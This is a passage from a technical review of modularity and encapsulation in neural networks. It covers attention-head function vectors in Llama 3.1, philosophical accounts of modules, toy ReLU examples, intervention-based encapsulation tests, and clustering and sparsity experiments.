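In Llama 3.1 8B, the 100 heads with the largest effects are mostly different from the 100 most invariant heads. The two properties are not opposed, however, because the lists share 28 heads, while two random sets of 100 from the model's 1,024 heads would share about ten.

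Opiełka and colleagues next compared what the two kinds of vector do. They wrote prompts with three antonym examples followed by two English-to-French translations, which a model normally continues by translating. Adding an antonym vector should turn it back towards antonyms. For the word "salty", Llama 3.1 70B initially gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows which tokens gained most, in percentage points:

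| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin French words for "sweet", so the function vector carried the language or layout of its source prompts along with the concept, while the concept vector raised the probability of the same English word each time. Across the seven concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect when the formats matched, and concept vectors were more consistent when the formats differed. In a further test with Spanish examples, concept vectors from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym, so they do not simply insert English words.

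The causal ranking could have favoured format-bound heads because each activation came from a prompt in the same format as the prompt that received it. As a control, Opiełka and colleagues repeated the intervention in Llama 3.1 70B with activations from a different format, using all six combinations of source and receiving format. In every combination, the five most effective heads included one to four of the five function-vector heads and no concept-vector heads. Interventions on multiple-choice prompts had almost no effect (at most 0.02), so those two rankings mean little. In the other four combinations, the effects were clear and the top five included three or four function-vector heads.

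The control also shows that heads can transfer a task between formats even though their outputs differ greatly between those formats. Two function vectors for the same concept are nearly at right angles when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Opiełka and colleagues infer that these heads have no format-independent representation of the concept that a linear method could find.

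That inference is too strong, because a head's output can vary mostly with format and still contain a subspace that does not depend on format at all. Function vectors from the same format have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part, with 90% of its squared length, and a concept part at right angles to it. Different concepts in one format would then have a similarity of 0.9 if their concept parts were unrelated. The same concept in two formats would have a similarity of only 0.1 if the format parts were unrelated, even with identical concept parts. The head would therefore count as format-bound in a ranking based on whole outputs.

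*From Stories to Features* (2026) calculated directions for 1,036 concepts using several prompt formats. Changing the format moved the directions in similar ways, and ten axes accounted for 71–75% of the movement. Subtracting each format's average output before comparing attention heads would show whether function vectors contain a concept component shared across formats.

The experiments show that the most causally effective components need not be the most invariant. They do not rule out an effect from invariant heads, since concept vectors changed the model's answers when the prompt already contained examples of the concept, though they did almost nothing without such examples. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that the concept-vector heads might detect a task that other heads carry out, or might be a backup that the model does not need for ordinary prompts. Ablating the concept-vector heads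 together, with and without the function-vector heads, would help decide between these explanations.

Other components may combine the two properties. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) describes components that are active across different styles of prompt for the same task and whose outputs correspond to words describing that task. According to that study, these components influence the mechanisms that retrieve the answer.

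## What a module is, and how it differs from a selective or invariant component

A module is a part of a system that performs a function with some independence from the rest. Selectivity and invariance describe how a component responds to inputs. A unit that responds only to dog heads, in every pose, is selective and invariant, but it might not be a module, because it could depend on information from all over the network.

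Psychologists, philosophers and neuroscientists have argued for decades about which kind of independence makes a component a module. Five of their accounts are directly relevant to neural networks, and each treats a different property as essential.

### Fodor's account: encapsulation

In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor listed five questions that help to classify a mental system. A typical module is domain specific (it deals with only one kind of content), innate, not assembled from simpler processes, hardwired (it has its own specific neural hardware), and autonomous (it does not share resources such as memory and attention with other systems). Fodor treated these properties as matters of degree and declined to give a strict definition. He added that the list omitted perhaps the most important aspect of modularity, which he called informational encapsulation.

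The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that an encapsulated system can use only its inputs and the information it stores internally, not information stored elsewhere in the mind. The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the knowledge that they are equal does not seem to reach the process that produces the visual impression.

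Fodor thought perception and language were modular in this sense but reasoning was not. Almost anything a person knows might be relevant to what else they should believe, so a system that forms beliefs needs access to the rest of memory.

Critics reply that even perception is not encapsulated. When people watch a video of someone saying "ga" while the soundtrack plays "ba", they hear "da". A defender of Fodor can answer that speech perception takes both sound and sight as inputs and is encapsulated from everything else. It is harder to explain this way why a single flash accompanied by two beeps looks like two flashes, because no single system obviously covers both flashes and beeps. The rest of a sentence also affects which speech sounds people hear. If a cough replaces the sound just before "eel", listeners hear "wheel" in a sentence about an axle and "peel" in a sentence about an orange.

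Some other evidence against encapsulation is weaker. People who had thrown a heavy ball at a target judged the target to be farther away than people who had thrown a light one, which could mean that effort changes what they see. But the effect disappeared in a follow-up study when researchers told people to go only by how far away the target looked.

The dispute about speech shows that encapsulation is always relative to a list of permitted inputs. If a defender can add to the list after every failed test, no experiment can refute the claim of encapsulation. A related problem, according to the encyclopedia, is that every system would be trivially encapsulated if everything it draws on counted as one of its inputs. Researchers therefore need to settle the list before they run the test.

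The philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed a weaker requirement, that a module must be unable to use at least some of the information outside it. This excludes very little in a neural network, since a unit that takes input from 999 of the 1,000 units in the layer below would qualify.

### Coltheart's account: domain specificity

In *Modularity and cognition*, Coltheart (1999) defined a module as a domain-specific system, with domain specificity both necessary and sufficient. Experiments can then test whether a given module is also innate or has any of Fodor's other features. This definition has the advantage that researchers can still call a face system a module if they discover that it uses outside information.

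It is hard to decide what counts as one domain. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* objects that nobody has specified how narrow a system's range of inputs must be. Faces could be a domain, but so could visible objects. The fusiform face area, a brain region that was once a leading candidate for a face module, is also active when people look at cars and birds. This could mean that it is not a module, or that it is a module for a wider domain. Selectivity scores have the same problem because they depend on which alternatives the researcher includes.

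Butterfill (2007), in *What are Modules and What Is Their Role in Development?*, raises a deeper objection to any definition that simply stipulates a property. His main example comes from Ken Cheng's experiments with rats. Rats use both the geometry of their surroundings and other features for many purposes, but Cheng found that lost rats used only the geometry to work out where they were. He explained this by proposing a module for spatial location that uses only geometric information. If "module" just means "encapsulated system", this explanation does little more than label the finding. Likewise, calling a system domain specific cannot explain why it handles only one domain. Butterfill argues that a good account should explain why such properties occur together, and suggests that modules carry out a special kind of computation.

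This objection has less force for artificial networks, because researchers can inspect the weights. If no connection leads from one group of units to another, that is a fact about the mechanism, and it can explain why information in the first group doesn't affect the second. The objection still applies when the only evidence for a module is the behaviour that the module is supposed to explain.

### Sternberg's account: separate modifiability

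Sternberg (2003), in *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules*, defines two processes within a task as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, a researcher needs one factor that affects process A but not B, and another that affects B but not A. His earlier paper, *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, calls this pattern selective influence.

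In one of Sternberg's examples, by Smulders and co-workers, a digit told 14 people which hand to respond with. The researchers used brain recordings to divide each reaction time in two, at the moment when activity in the motor cortex began to favour one hand. They varied how clear the digit was and whether the response needed one keystroke or three. The table gives the effects in milliseconds, with standard errors:

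| Factor | Effect on time before the division | Effect on time after the division |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity of the digit | 34 ± 6 | 1 ± 8 |
| Number of keystrokes | 4 ± 8 | 21 ± 7 |

Each factor clearly affected one part and barely affected the other, which suggests that separate processes interpret the digit and start the response.

Half of this evidence consists of effects close to zero. Sternberg warns that a non-significant result cannot establish invariance, because the experiment may have been too imprecise to detect a real effect. With 14 people, a 95% confidence interval around the 4-millisecond effect extends to about 21 milliseconds, which is as large as the effect of keystrokes on the second part. Sternberg notes that the standard errors are probably too high, so this interval may be too wide. He recommends reporting the interval and deciding what size of effect would be negligible.

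Artificial networks largely remove the problem of noise, because a researcher can run the same input twice and get the same activations. But finding no effect on one set of inputs does not rule out a large effect on others.

Sternberg also distinguishes processes from processors. A process is a step that takes place over time, like a box in a flow chart, while a processor is a part of a machine, like an element in a circuit diagram. The process that a brain region carries out may not be separately modifiable, even if the region looks like a module because it is active only in one kind of task. For example, the region might supply attention that several later processes need, so changing what it does would change them too.

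This problem arises throughout layered networks, because earlier components feed later ones. If a researcher measures activations, changing an early component will usually change the activations of components that depend on it, so only components that work in parallel could count as modules. Smulders and co-workers avoided this by measuring how long each process took instead of what it produced. In a network, the equivalent might be to check whether retraining one component changes the rule by which another turns its inputs into outputs. Sternberg leaves open whether separate modifiability is too strong or too weak a criterion.

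### Simon's account: near-decomposability

Few parts of a complex system are completely independent. *The architecture of complexity* (Simon, 1962) therefore focuses on nearly decomposable systems, in which interactions between parts are weak but not negligible compared with those within each part.

His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If T is a cubicle's temperature and rᵢⱼ measures how easily heat flows between cubicles i and j, then, for cubicles of equal heat capacity,

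rate of change of Tᵢ = Σ rᵢⱼ(Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

where the sum runs over all the other cubicles. Take two rooms of two cubicles each. Let r be 1 between cubicles in the same room, 0.01 between one pair of cubicles on either side of the dividing wall, and 0 otherwise. Temperature differences within a room then shrink about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms.

In the short run, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist. In the long run, the rooms affect each other, but only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building. Researchers who look for modules in a neural network often hope for something similar, because they could then understand each part by itself and briefly summarize its effect on the others.

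Paul Cilliers, who wrote an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, considers this hope a little too optimistic. He argues that connections that cut across the parts of a complex system are nonlinear, and that their effects are therefore difficult to predict. Heat flow is linear, so a small coefficient guarantees a small flow for a given temperature difference. With a threshold, a weak connection can have a large effect. Suppose a network answers "dog" when x + 0.01y exceeds 1, where x comes from one part and y from another. If x is 0.995, changing y from 0 to 1 changes the answer, even though the connection from y is a hundredth as strong as the one from x.

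Simon's distinction between the short run and the long run also has no direct counterpart in a network that computes its output in a single pass. The strengths of the interactions can still be compared, but there is no period in which each part settles before the others affect it.

Simon also cautions that complex systems not organised in this way may escape our observation and understanding, because analysing them would require tracking too many interactions at once. Finding modules in the parts of a network that researchers have managed to explain is therefore weak evidence that the rest of the network contains them.

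### Network science: dense and sparse connections

Network scientists represent a system as a graph of nodes joined by connections. They define a module as a group of nodes with many connections among themselves and few to the rest. *Moving Forward (and Beyond) the Modularity Debate* recommends this approach because it replaces vague terms with a calculation. One of the most prominent measures, developed by Mark Newman, compares the number of connections inside the groups with the number expected if connections were placed at random.

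For example, a graph might have two groups of four nodes, with every node connected to the other three in its group and a single connection joining the groups. Of the 13 connections, 12 lie inside a group. Random rewiring that kept each node's number of connections would put about 6.5 inside a group on average. The score is the difference divided by the total number of connections, (12 − 6.5)/13, or 0.42. A score near zero means the groups contain about as many connections as expected by chance.

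The modules found in a network depend on what its connections represent. Structural modules are based on physical connections, which in an artificial network would be the weights. Network scientists define functional modules by correlations in activity and effective modules by causal influence. Two units that receive the same input can belong to the same functional module even if neither affects the other.

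A score based only on weights can describe a network's wiring precisely, but it does not by itself show what the network's parts do. It also leaves out the biases, the constants added to each unit's input. A unit with a very large negative bias never becomes active, but the score would still count all its connections.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) varied how sparsely two sub-networks of an artificial network were connected. Three measures of specialisation all rose as the connections became sparser, but a network with moderately high structural modularity could still have almost no specialisation. Only extreme sparsity ensured that the sub-networks specialised.

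*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) likewise reports that forcing the weights into clusters reduced accuracy and did not give the clusters meaningful roles. When groups of units instead competed for inputs during training, accuracy stayed close to normal and the groups' activations became correlated with particular classes of input. This correlation is a form of selectivity, so it supports a claim of domain specificity, but it does not show that each group works without information from the others.

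### Four criteria for a module

Much of the disagreement between these accounts comes from treating several properties as one. It is clearer to separate four criteria. The table applies each of them to a proposed module for recognising shapes:

| Criterion | What the claim means | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | Only shape tasks engage the module | It is also active in a task that does not involve shape |
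| Encapsulation | Information outside a specified set of inputs does not affect its computation | Changing a component outside that set changes its output |
| Separability | One can change or damage shape recognition and leave colour recognition intact, or the reverse | Every change to one function also changes the other |
| Localisation | A limited set of components recognises shapes and does nothing else | The work is spread across most of the network, or the components also recognise colours |

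Near-decomposability and dense wiring are not on the list because they describe how strongly parts interact or connect. Weak interactions make encapsulation and separability more likely, but a researcher still has to test for both.

Localisation here means what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strong localisation, which requires circuitry that is limited in extent and dedicated to one system, though its components need not be adjacent. A function can be domain specific and encapsulated without being localised, as the neuroscientist Michael Anderson argues, because the same brain region can contribute to several functional modules. In an artificial network, how localised a function looks also depends on whether the researcher examines units or directions, because rotating a layer's axes can spread a compact module over many units.

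Domain specificity is the criterion closest to selectivity, but a module can be domain specific even if none of its units is selective for a single feature. A face module might consist of units that each respond to a mixture of expression, age and angle. Nor does having a selective unit make a system domain specific, since a dog-selective unit may feed a component that also handles cats and cars.

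Encapsulation is easy to confuse with invariance. Encapsulation from the colour pathway is a stronger claim than invariance to colour, because it also means that the component is unaffected by changes to that pathway that no input would produce.

### A small network for shape and colour

A few units are enough to show which of these properties imply which others. Let s be a binary shape variable, with 1 for round and 0 for square, and let c be a binary colour variable, with 1 for red and 0 for blue. Let t be a third binary variable, such as whether the object has stripes. All combinations are equally likely. Now consider four components:

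- B = ReLU(s + c − 1), which is active only for red, round objects.
- K = 3, a unit with a constant output.
- A = ReLU(p − q), which reads two earlier units, p = s + c and q = c.
- X = u − 2v, which reads two earlier units, u = ReLU(s + t) and v = ReLU(s + t − 1).

The table gives each component's class selectivity index for shape, whether its response changes when only the input colour changes, and whether any path of non-zero weights leads to it from c:

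| Component | Shape index | Response changes with colour | Path from colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| K | 0 | No | No |
| A | 1 | No | Yes |
| X | 0 | No | No |

**Selectivity does not imply invariance.** B's mean activation is 0.5 for round objects and 0 for square ones, so its shape index is 0.5/0.5, or 1. But its response to round objects depends on colour: its activation is 1 for a red one and 0 for a blue one. B's colour index is also 1, by the same calculation, so a researcher who tested only shape would give B a misleading label.

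**Invariance does not imply selectivity.** K, like any constant unit, is invariant to colour but selective for nothing.

**Selectivity and invariance together do not imply encapsulation.** On every natural input, the colour terms in A cancel:

A = ReLU((s + c) − c) = ReLU(s) = s

A therefore gives 1 for every round object and 0 for every square one. No set of test images, however large, would reveal any effect of colour. But A still reads q, which carries colour and nothing else. If a researcher replaces q with its value on another input, where the colour is c′, the terms no longer cancel:

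A = ReLU(s + c − c′)

For a blue, round object, s = 1 and c = 0. If the replacement comes from a red object, c′ = 1 and A becomes ReLU(1 + 0 − 1) = 0, so it misses the shape. There are four cases in which the two colours differ:

| s | c | c′ | A normally | A after replacing q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four results are wrong. The last is right only because ReLU turns −1 into 0. A is a perfect, colour-invariant shape detector, but it is not encapsulated from the colour pathway.

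The replacement creates a state that never occurs in ordinary use, because p and q always come from the same object. This is why A works perfectly in ordinary use, but the dependence matters as soon as someone changes the network. Suppose an engineer doubles q to improve a colour detector elsewhere. A becomes ReLU(s + c − 2c), or ReLU(s − c), which is 0 for red, round objects, so the shape detector now misses half the round objects.

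A defender could also add q to A's list of permitted inputs, as Fodor's defenders did when they allowed sight as an input to speech perception. It would then be correct that A is encapsulated from everything except p and q, but this would not establish whether A is independent of colour.

**Encapsulation does not imply selectivity.** X gives the exclusive-or of s and t, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. If both are 1, then u = 2 and v = 1, so X = 2 − 2 = 0. No part of this subnetwork receives colour information, so it is encapsulated from colour. But neither u nor v is selective for one variable over the other, since u has an index of 0.5 for both s and t, and v has an index of 1 for both. The output X has an index of 0 for each, because it is active for half the round objects and half the square ones. A search for shape-selective outputs would therefore miss X, even though calculating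 X requires knowing the shape.

**Encapsulation and separate modifiability do not imply each other.** Sternberg lists it as an open question whether the two are equivalent, and the network gives counterexamples in both directions. Changing the shape changes A but not q, and changing the colour changes q but not A. A and q therefore pass a test of selective influence with shape and colour as factors, even though q is a direct input to A. Adding a component Y = X + c gives the counterexample in the other direction. X is still encapsulated from colour, but intervening on X alone also changes Y. An encapsulated component can still affect the rest of the network, which is one reason why researchers look for a double dissociation, in which damage to each of two components impairs a different function.

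### What follows when there is no path

If no path leads from c to a component, then intervening on c cannot change that component. The component's value depends only on the variables and units that have a path to it, and changing c changes none of them.

Some real networks provide this guarantee by design. A unit in an early convolutional layer receives input from only one patch of the image, so changing pixels outside the patch cannot affect it. Many language models prevent each token from receiving information from later tokens, so replacing the last word of a sentence cannot change any activation at the first word.

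The component may still be correlated with c in the data, just as a unit that detects collars can look selective for dogs. Suppose 90% of round objects are red and 90% of square objects are blue. A probe could then predict colour with 90% accuracy from a unit that only copies s, even though the unit has no path from colour. Similarly, activations at an early word can help predict a later word that cannot influence them. So neither a selectivity score nor a probe can show that information about colour reached a component through a colour pathway.

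A component can be invariant to an input even when a path connects them, so invariance doesn't show that no path exists. For example, two paths lead from c to A, one through p and one through q, and their effects cancel. Intervening on c doesn't change A, but intervening on q does.

In most trained networks, nearly all the weights between neighbouring layers are non-zero, so some path leads from almost any earlier component to almost any later one. A claim that no path exists is therefore usually false, and the useful claim is that outside information has only a small effect. Researchers have to measure that effect by changing components inside the network, because a cancellation like the one in A would make it undetectable in any test that changes only the input.

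## Testing whether a component is encapsulated

To test whether a component is encapsulated, a researcher holds its permitted inputs fixed, changes everything else by intervention, and checks whether the component responds:

1. List the permitted inputs in advance.
2. Run the network on a base input, and record the activations of the component and its permitted inputs.
3. Run it on the base input again. Hold the permitted inputs at their recorded values, and replace the other activations that feed the component with their values on a source input.
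4. Measure how far the component's activations have moved.

The researcher holds the permitted inputs fixed because other components can affect them. Changing a colour unit, for example, might change a permitted edge unit, and a component can respond to that change and still be encapsulated. If the component contains several units, the researcher should measure all of them, since a later unit can cancel an outside effect on an earlier one.

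The size of the movement needs a scale. Let f(a, b) be the component's activation when its permitted inputs have the values a and everything else has the values b, and let a′ and b′ be the values on a source input. One possible score is

leakage = mean of [f(a, b′) − f(a, b)]² / mean of [f(a′, b′) − f(a, b)]²

The numerator measures the effect of swapping only the outside information, and the denominator measures how much the component normally differs between two inputs. An encapsulated component scores 0, and a constant one gives 0/0.

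The shape detector A = ReLU(p − q) from the previous section has p (shape plus colour) as its only permitted input. Swapping q, which carries colour, changes A by 1 in three of the eight equally likely combinations of shape, colour and source colour, so the numerator is 3/8. Two random objects differ in shape half the time, so the denominator is 1/2, and the leakage is 0.75.

Many studies of modules intervene in the opposite direction, changing the module and observing the network's behaviour. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) found groups of units in networks trained to navigate. In one network, intervening on one group reduced up and down moves by 91%, and intervening on another reduced left and right moves by 42%. These results are good evidence of what each group affects, but they don't show what influences the group itself. *Modular Cognitive Architecture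 Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise ablates units critical for one task while the model performs another, which tests separability.

### Information that a component can reach but does not use

In a transformer, nearly every component can receive information from every earlier one through the shared residual stream, so a test of encapsulation should determine which of that information the component uses.

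Suppose the residual stream contains shape along a direction d₁ and colour along a direction d₂, so that h = s·d₁ + c·d₂. A unit with weights w receives

w·h = s(w·d₁) + c(w·d₂)

If w is at right angles to d₂, the colour term is zero, so colour does not affect the unit even though its input vector contains colour. In a layer with superposition, many directions are only nearly at right angles, so w·d₂ might be 0.01. One such feature hardly matters if w·d₁ is 1, but 100 of them active at once could affect the unit as much as shape does.

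Transformers complicate this by rescaling the residual stream before each component reads it, an operation called LayerNorm. A simplified version divides the vector by its length. If the vector has a shape part of length 3 and a perpendicular colour part of length 4, its total length is 5, and the unit receives 3/5, or 0.6. Without the colour part, the unit receives 3/3, or 1. Colour therefore affects the unit's input even though the unit's weight on colour is zero.

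Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, encountered this effect when ablating parts of vision transformers. LayerNorm amplified whatever remained, which let a few components compensate for the missing ones. To prevent this, Zhang never let LayerNorm divide by less than the intact model's scale on the same image. A researcher testing encapsulation has to decide beforehand whether the scale is a permitted input.

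### Looking for modules in the weights

A large network has too many possible groups of units to test them all, so researchers often use the weights to choose which groups to test. Filan (2024), in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, turns a network into a graph by making each unit a node and joining units in adjacent layers. The strength of a connection is the absolute value of its weight. In a convolutional network, the nodes are channels (filters applied across the whole image), and the strength is the sum of the absolute weights linking two channels.

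The previous section introduced the modularity score Q, which is higher when more connections fall inside groups than chance would predict. Filan uses the normalised cut, which is lower when groups are better separated:

n-cut = Σ (connection strength leaving group i) / (total connection strength of the units in group i)

The denominator sums each unit's connections, so it counts a connection between two members of a group twice. In the earlier graph of two fully connected groups of four, each group has six internal connections and one leading out. Each denominator is 2 × 6 + 1 = 13, so the n-cut is 2/13, or 0.15. Dividing the n-cut by the number of groups gives the average share of a group's connection strength that leads outside it, which is 8% here.

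Finding the grouping with the lowest n-cut is intractable for large graphs, so Filan uses an approximation called spectral clustering. This method assigns each unit a position in a low-dimensional space, placing strongly connected units close together, and then groups nearby units.

Some grouping will look good in almost any network with uneven weights. Filan therefore shuffles the weights within each layer many times and runs the same clustering on every shuffled copy. The table gives the share of connection strength that leads outside a group, for networks with four hidden layers divided into ten groups. Each figure is an average over ten networks, after a pruning procedure that set 90% of the weights to zero:

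| Training images | Dropout | Trained network | Shuffled copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | No | 71% | 74% |
| Handwritten digits | Yes | 67% | 74% |
| Clothing | No | 70% | 73% |
| Clothing | Yes | 65% | 73% |

Of these 40 networks, 39 were more clusterable than all 320 of their shuffled copies, so the difference from chance is reliable. But around two-thirds of each group's connection strength is still in connections to units outside the group, which gives little reason to expect encapsulation.

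The finding does not hold everywhere. With two groups instead of ten, no network was more clusterable than all of its shuffled copies. Six large ImageNet classifiers were reliably more clusterable than their shuffled copies, but after pruning, small convolutional networks were not.

Clusters also appear when the task has no natural parts. Filan trained ten networks without dropout on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. All ten memorised the labels, and each was more clusterable than all its shuffled copies. Networks given 60,000 such images could not memorise them and were not more clusterable in this way. Clustering seems to accompany learning of any kind, so it is weak evidence that a network has divided its task into subtasks.

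Removing one of Filan's clusters usually reduced accuracy more than removing a random group of units, although the clusters did not seem to specialise in particular classes. These tests measure a cluster's effect on accuracy and its specialisation, so they do not show whether it is encapsulated.

### What a graph score leaves out

Two networks can compute the same function and get different graph scores. Doubling a ReLU unit's bias and all its incoming weights, then halving its outgoing weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Suppose a unit has one incoming connection from its own group and one outgoing connection to another group, both of strength 1. Half of its connection strength leaves the group. After the rescaling, the strengths are 2 and 0.5, so only a fifth leaves the group. Filan had to prevent this rescaling when training networks to be more clusterable.

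Zhang's experiment shows that a large change in a graph score need not mean the computations have become more or less separate. Zhang pruned a vision transformer and measured the gap in n-cut between shuffled copies and the real network. The gap rose from 0.27 to 0.54 with 70% of the weights removed, and to 1.03 with 90% removed.

Zhang then looked for class circuits, small sets of nodes that can each reproduce the model's decisions about one class while every other node is held at its average activation. The average circuit contained 15.0% of the nodes in the original model. In the main pruned models, circuits matched for how well they reproduced each model's decisions were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Relative to circuit size, the core of nodes shared by almost all classes hardly changed at 70% pruning and was about 11% larger at 90%. The circuits therefore remained just as entangled,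 although the weights had become more modular. A real increase in separation should have reduced this sharing, though sharing does not measure encapsulation directly.

Weights also show only where information could travel. Researchers could instead measure the mutual information between two groups of units, which is the number of bits by which knowing one group's activations reduces uncertainty about the other's. But a group that detects dogs and a group that detects collars will share information even if no connection joins them, because many dogs wear collars. Subtracting the information both groups get from the image does not solve this, because the image determines every activation in an ordinary network. The remaining mutual information is therefore zero even if one group feeds the other.

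Intervention avoids both errors. Replacing the collar group's activations with those from a different photograph breaks the group's usual relationship with the image, so any resulting change in the dog group must come from the collar group. This is the encapsulation test with the collar group as the outside information. Observational measures can still help decide where to intervene. *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?* (2021) used estimates of information flow to choose edits that changed a network's output.

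### Grouping units by their causes or by their effects

Another approach ignores the weights and groups units that behave alike. This requires a definition of "alike", and Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, show that the choice largely determines the groups. They trained 270 small digit classifiers and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. In each hidden layer of 64 units, they measured the similarity of every pair in four ways, each with and without normalisation:

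- Covariance is high if the two units' activations vary together across images.
- Input sensitivity is high if the same small changes to the pixels affect both units.
- Output sensitivity is high if small changes to either unit move the network's outputs in similar ways.
- Loss interaction is high if one unit's effect on the loss depends on the other unit's activation.

Covariance and input sensitivity are upstream measures, which depend on what drives the units, while output sensitivity and loss interaction are downstream measures, which depend on how the units affect the result. For each measure, Lange and colleagues found the grouping with the highest Q, using similarities in place of connection strengths.

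The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which units belonged together, and so did the downstream measures, but there was little agreement between upstream and downstream measures. This disagreement was already present in 500 untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly.

Two units can belong together downstream, based on the outputs they affect, but not upstream, based on what they respond to. For example, a unit that detects beds and a unit that detects lamps may respond to different photographs but both raise the score for "bedroom". The reverse is true of two units that both detect wheels, if one feeds "car" and the other feeds "bicycle".

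Finding either kind of group does not test encapsulation, because units in the same layer of these networks never receive input from one another and so are encapsulated from their neighbours whatever the clustering finds. It is harder to determine whether a group depends on information from elsewhere in the layer below, and similarity scores do not measure this.

The experiment also gives a reason to distrust high values of Q. Lange and colleagues expected dropout to lower Q by spreading functions over many units, but it raised Q more than any other form of regularisation. They attribute this to dropout making units near-copies of each other, so that one can replace another that is missing. The copies form tight clusters but are not modules in any ordinary sense. The same effect may explain why dropout made Filan's networks more clusterable.

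### Two subnetworks with a controlled connection

In trained networks, nobody knows in advance what the modules should be. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, avoided this by building the modules themselves. They connected two recurrent subnetworks, in which units feed back to one another over several time steps, and gave each its own handwritten digit as input. The network had to answer with one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and with the other digit otherwise.

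The task has an obvious modular solution, in which each subnetwork recognises its own digit and sends the other only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

Béna and Goodman controlled how easily the subnetworks could communicate. Each had n units with all possible internal connections, and a fraction p of the n² possible connections ran in each direction between them. There are then 2n² connections inside the groups and 2pn² between them, so the share inside is 1/(1 + p). Random wiring would put half inside, which gives

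Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when p is 1 and approaches its maximum of 0.5 as p approaches 0.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, the extended version that appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025, measures specialisation in three ways:

- Probing: after training, a separate network learns to identify each digit from one subnetwork's activations.
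- Ablation: a readout learns to identify the digits from both subnetworks together, and the researchers then blank out one subnetwork and record how much accuracy falls for each digit.
- Correlation: the researchers compare a subnetwork's activations on pairs of inputs that share one digit but can differ in the other, and check whether they are more alike than on random pairs.

Each measure gives a subnetwork a score for each digit, where 0 is the chance or baseline level and 1 is the maximum. A subnetwork's specialisation is its score for the first digit minus its score for the second, and the network's specialisation is half the gap between these two differences. If each subnetwork scores 1 for its own digit and 0.6 for the other, the differences are 0.4 and −0.4, and the network's specialisation is 0.4.

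In the 2021 experiments, with 100 units in each subnetwork, the table shows how specialisation varied with the number of connections:

| Connections in each direction | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 of 10,000 | 0.35 | Little or none |
| About 1,100 | 0.40 | Substantial rise begins on one measure |
| About 100 | 0.49 | Rise begins on the other two measures |

The measure that rose earliest used weight masks, which the later version replaced with ablation. The later experiments used 25 units in each subnetwork and gave the same overall result. Specialisation was still weak when Q was above 0.4 and rose sharply only near the maximum of 0.5.

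A Q of 0.4 is 80% of the highest value possible for two equal groups, and many researchers would call such a network highly modular. It can still fail to specialise because even a few dozen connections can carry far more than one bit, and the training objective does not discourage the subnetworks from sharing the rest of their information.

Specialisation depended on the inputs and the size of the subnetworks as well as the wiring. When both subnetworks saw both digits, they specialised less, and the ones that did specialise were mainly those too small to recognise two digits alone. Specialisation also fell when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one was then usually enough to identify the other.

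Béna and Goodman list encapsulation among the properties of a module, but none of their three measures is designed to test it. Their correlation measure comes closest. Each subnetwork receives only its own image, so a change in the other image can affect it only through the connections between them. However, the pairs being compared share a digit but not necessarily the same image of it, so differences in handwriting also change the activations. Showing a subnetwork exactly the same image while changing the other one would isolate the other image's effect.

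A later experiment gave more direct evidence by replacing both images with noise and then switching the digits on at different times. When only one digit was visible, the subnetwork that still received noise began to represent the other's digit. That information could only have come from outside, so the subnetwork was not encapsulated at that moment. Specialisation could also drop as soon as densely connected subnetworks began to communicate, so a claim of encapsulation in a recurrent network needs to include the time step.

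### Training components to be separate

If sparse wiring is not enough, training can penalise shared information directly. In *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*, Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) trained recurrent networks either to remember two independent bits or to separate a mixture of two chaotic signals. During training, a second network estimated the mutual information between two groups of units, and they added this estimate to the loss so that training reduced it.

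The networks performed well, and their groups developed clearly different functions even though the weights were only moderately separated. The difference appeared in the activations before it did in the weights, which suggests that function can shape wiring as well as the other way around.

Tomoda and colleagues judged separation by correlations and weights, so they did not test encapsulation. Low mutual information does not guarantee encapsulation either. Suppose a unit y computes the exclusive-or of a bit x from another group and a random bit r from its own. Because r is random, x and y have zero mutual information, but flipping x always flips y, so y is not encapsulated from the other group.

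*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* divides a layer into blocks of units that compete for each input. The block whose activation has the largest overall size stays active, and the others are set to zero. Two extra loss terms encourage a clear winner for each image and equal use of the blocks across images. Nothing in training specifies which classes each block should handle, but on 100 ImageNet classes, classes in the same broad category went to the same block about three times as often as expected by chance.

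The study measures specialisation by the mutual information between an image's class and the winning block, which shows how selectively the blocks are used. The method also makes the blocks independent in one sense, because the winning block has to work while the others in its layer are silent. When all the blocks stayed active during training, they also became selective for particular classes, but they depended on one another and did not work well alone.

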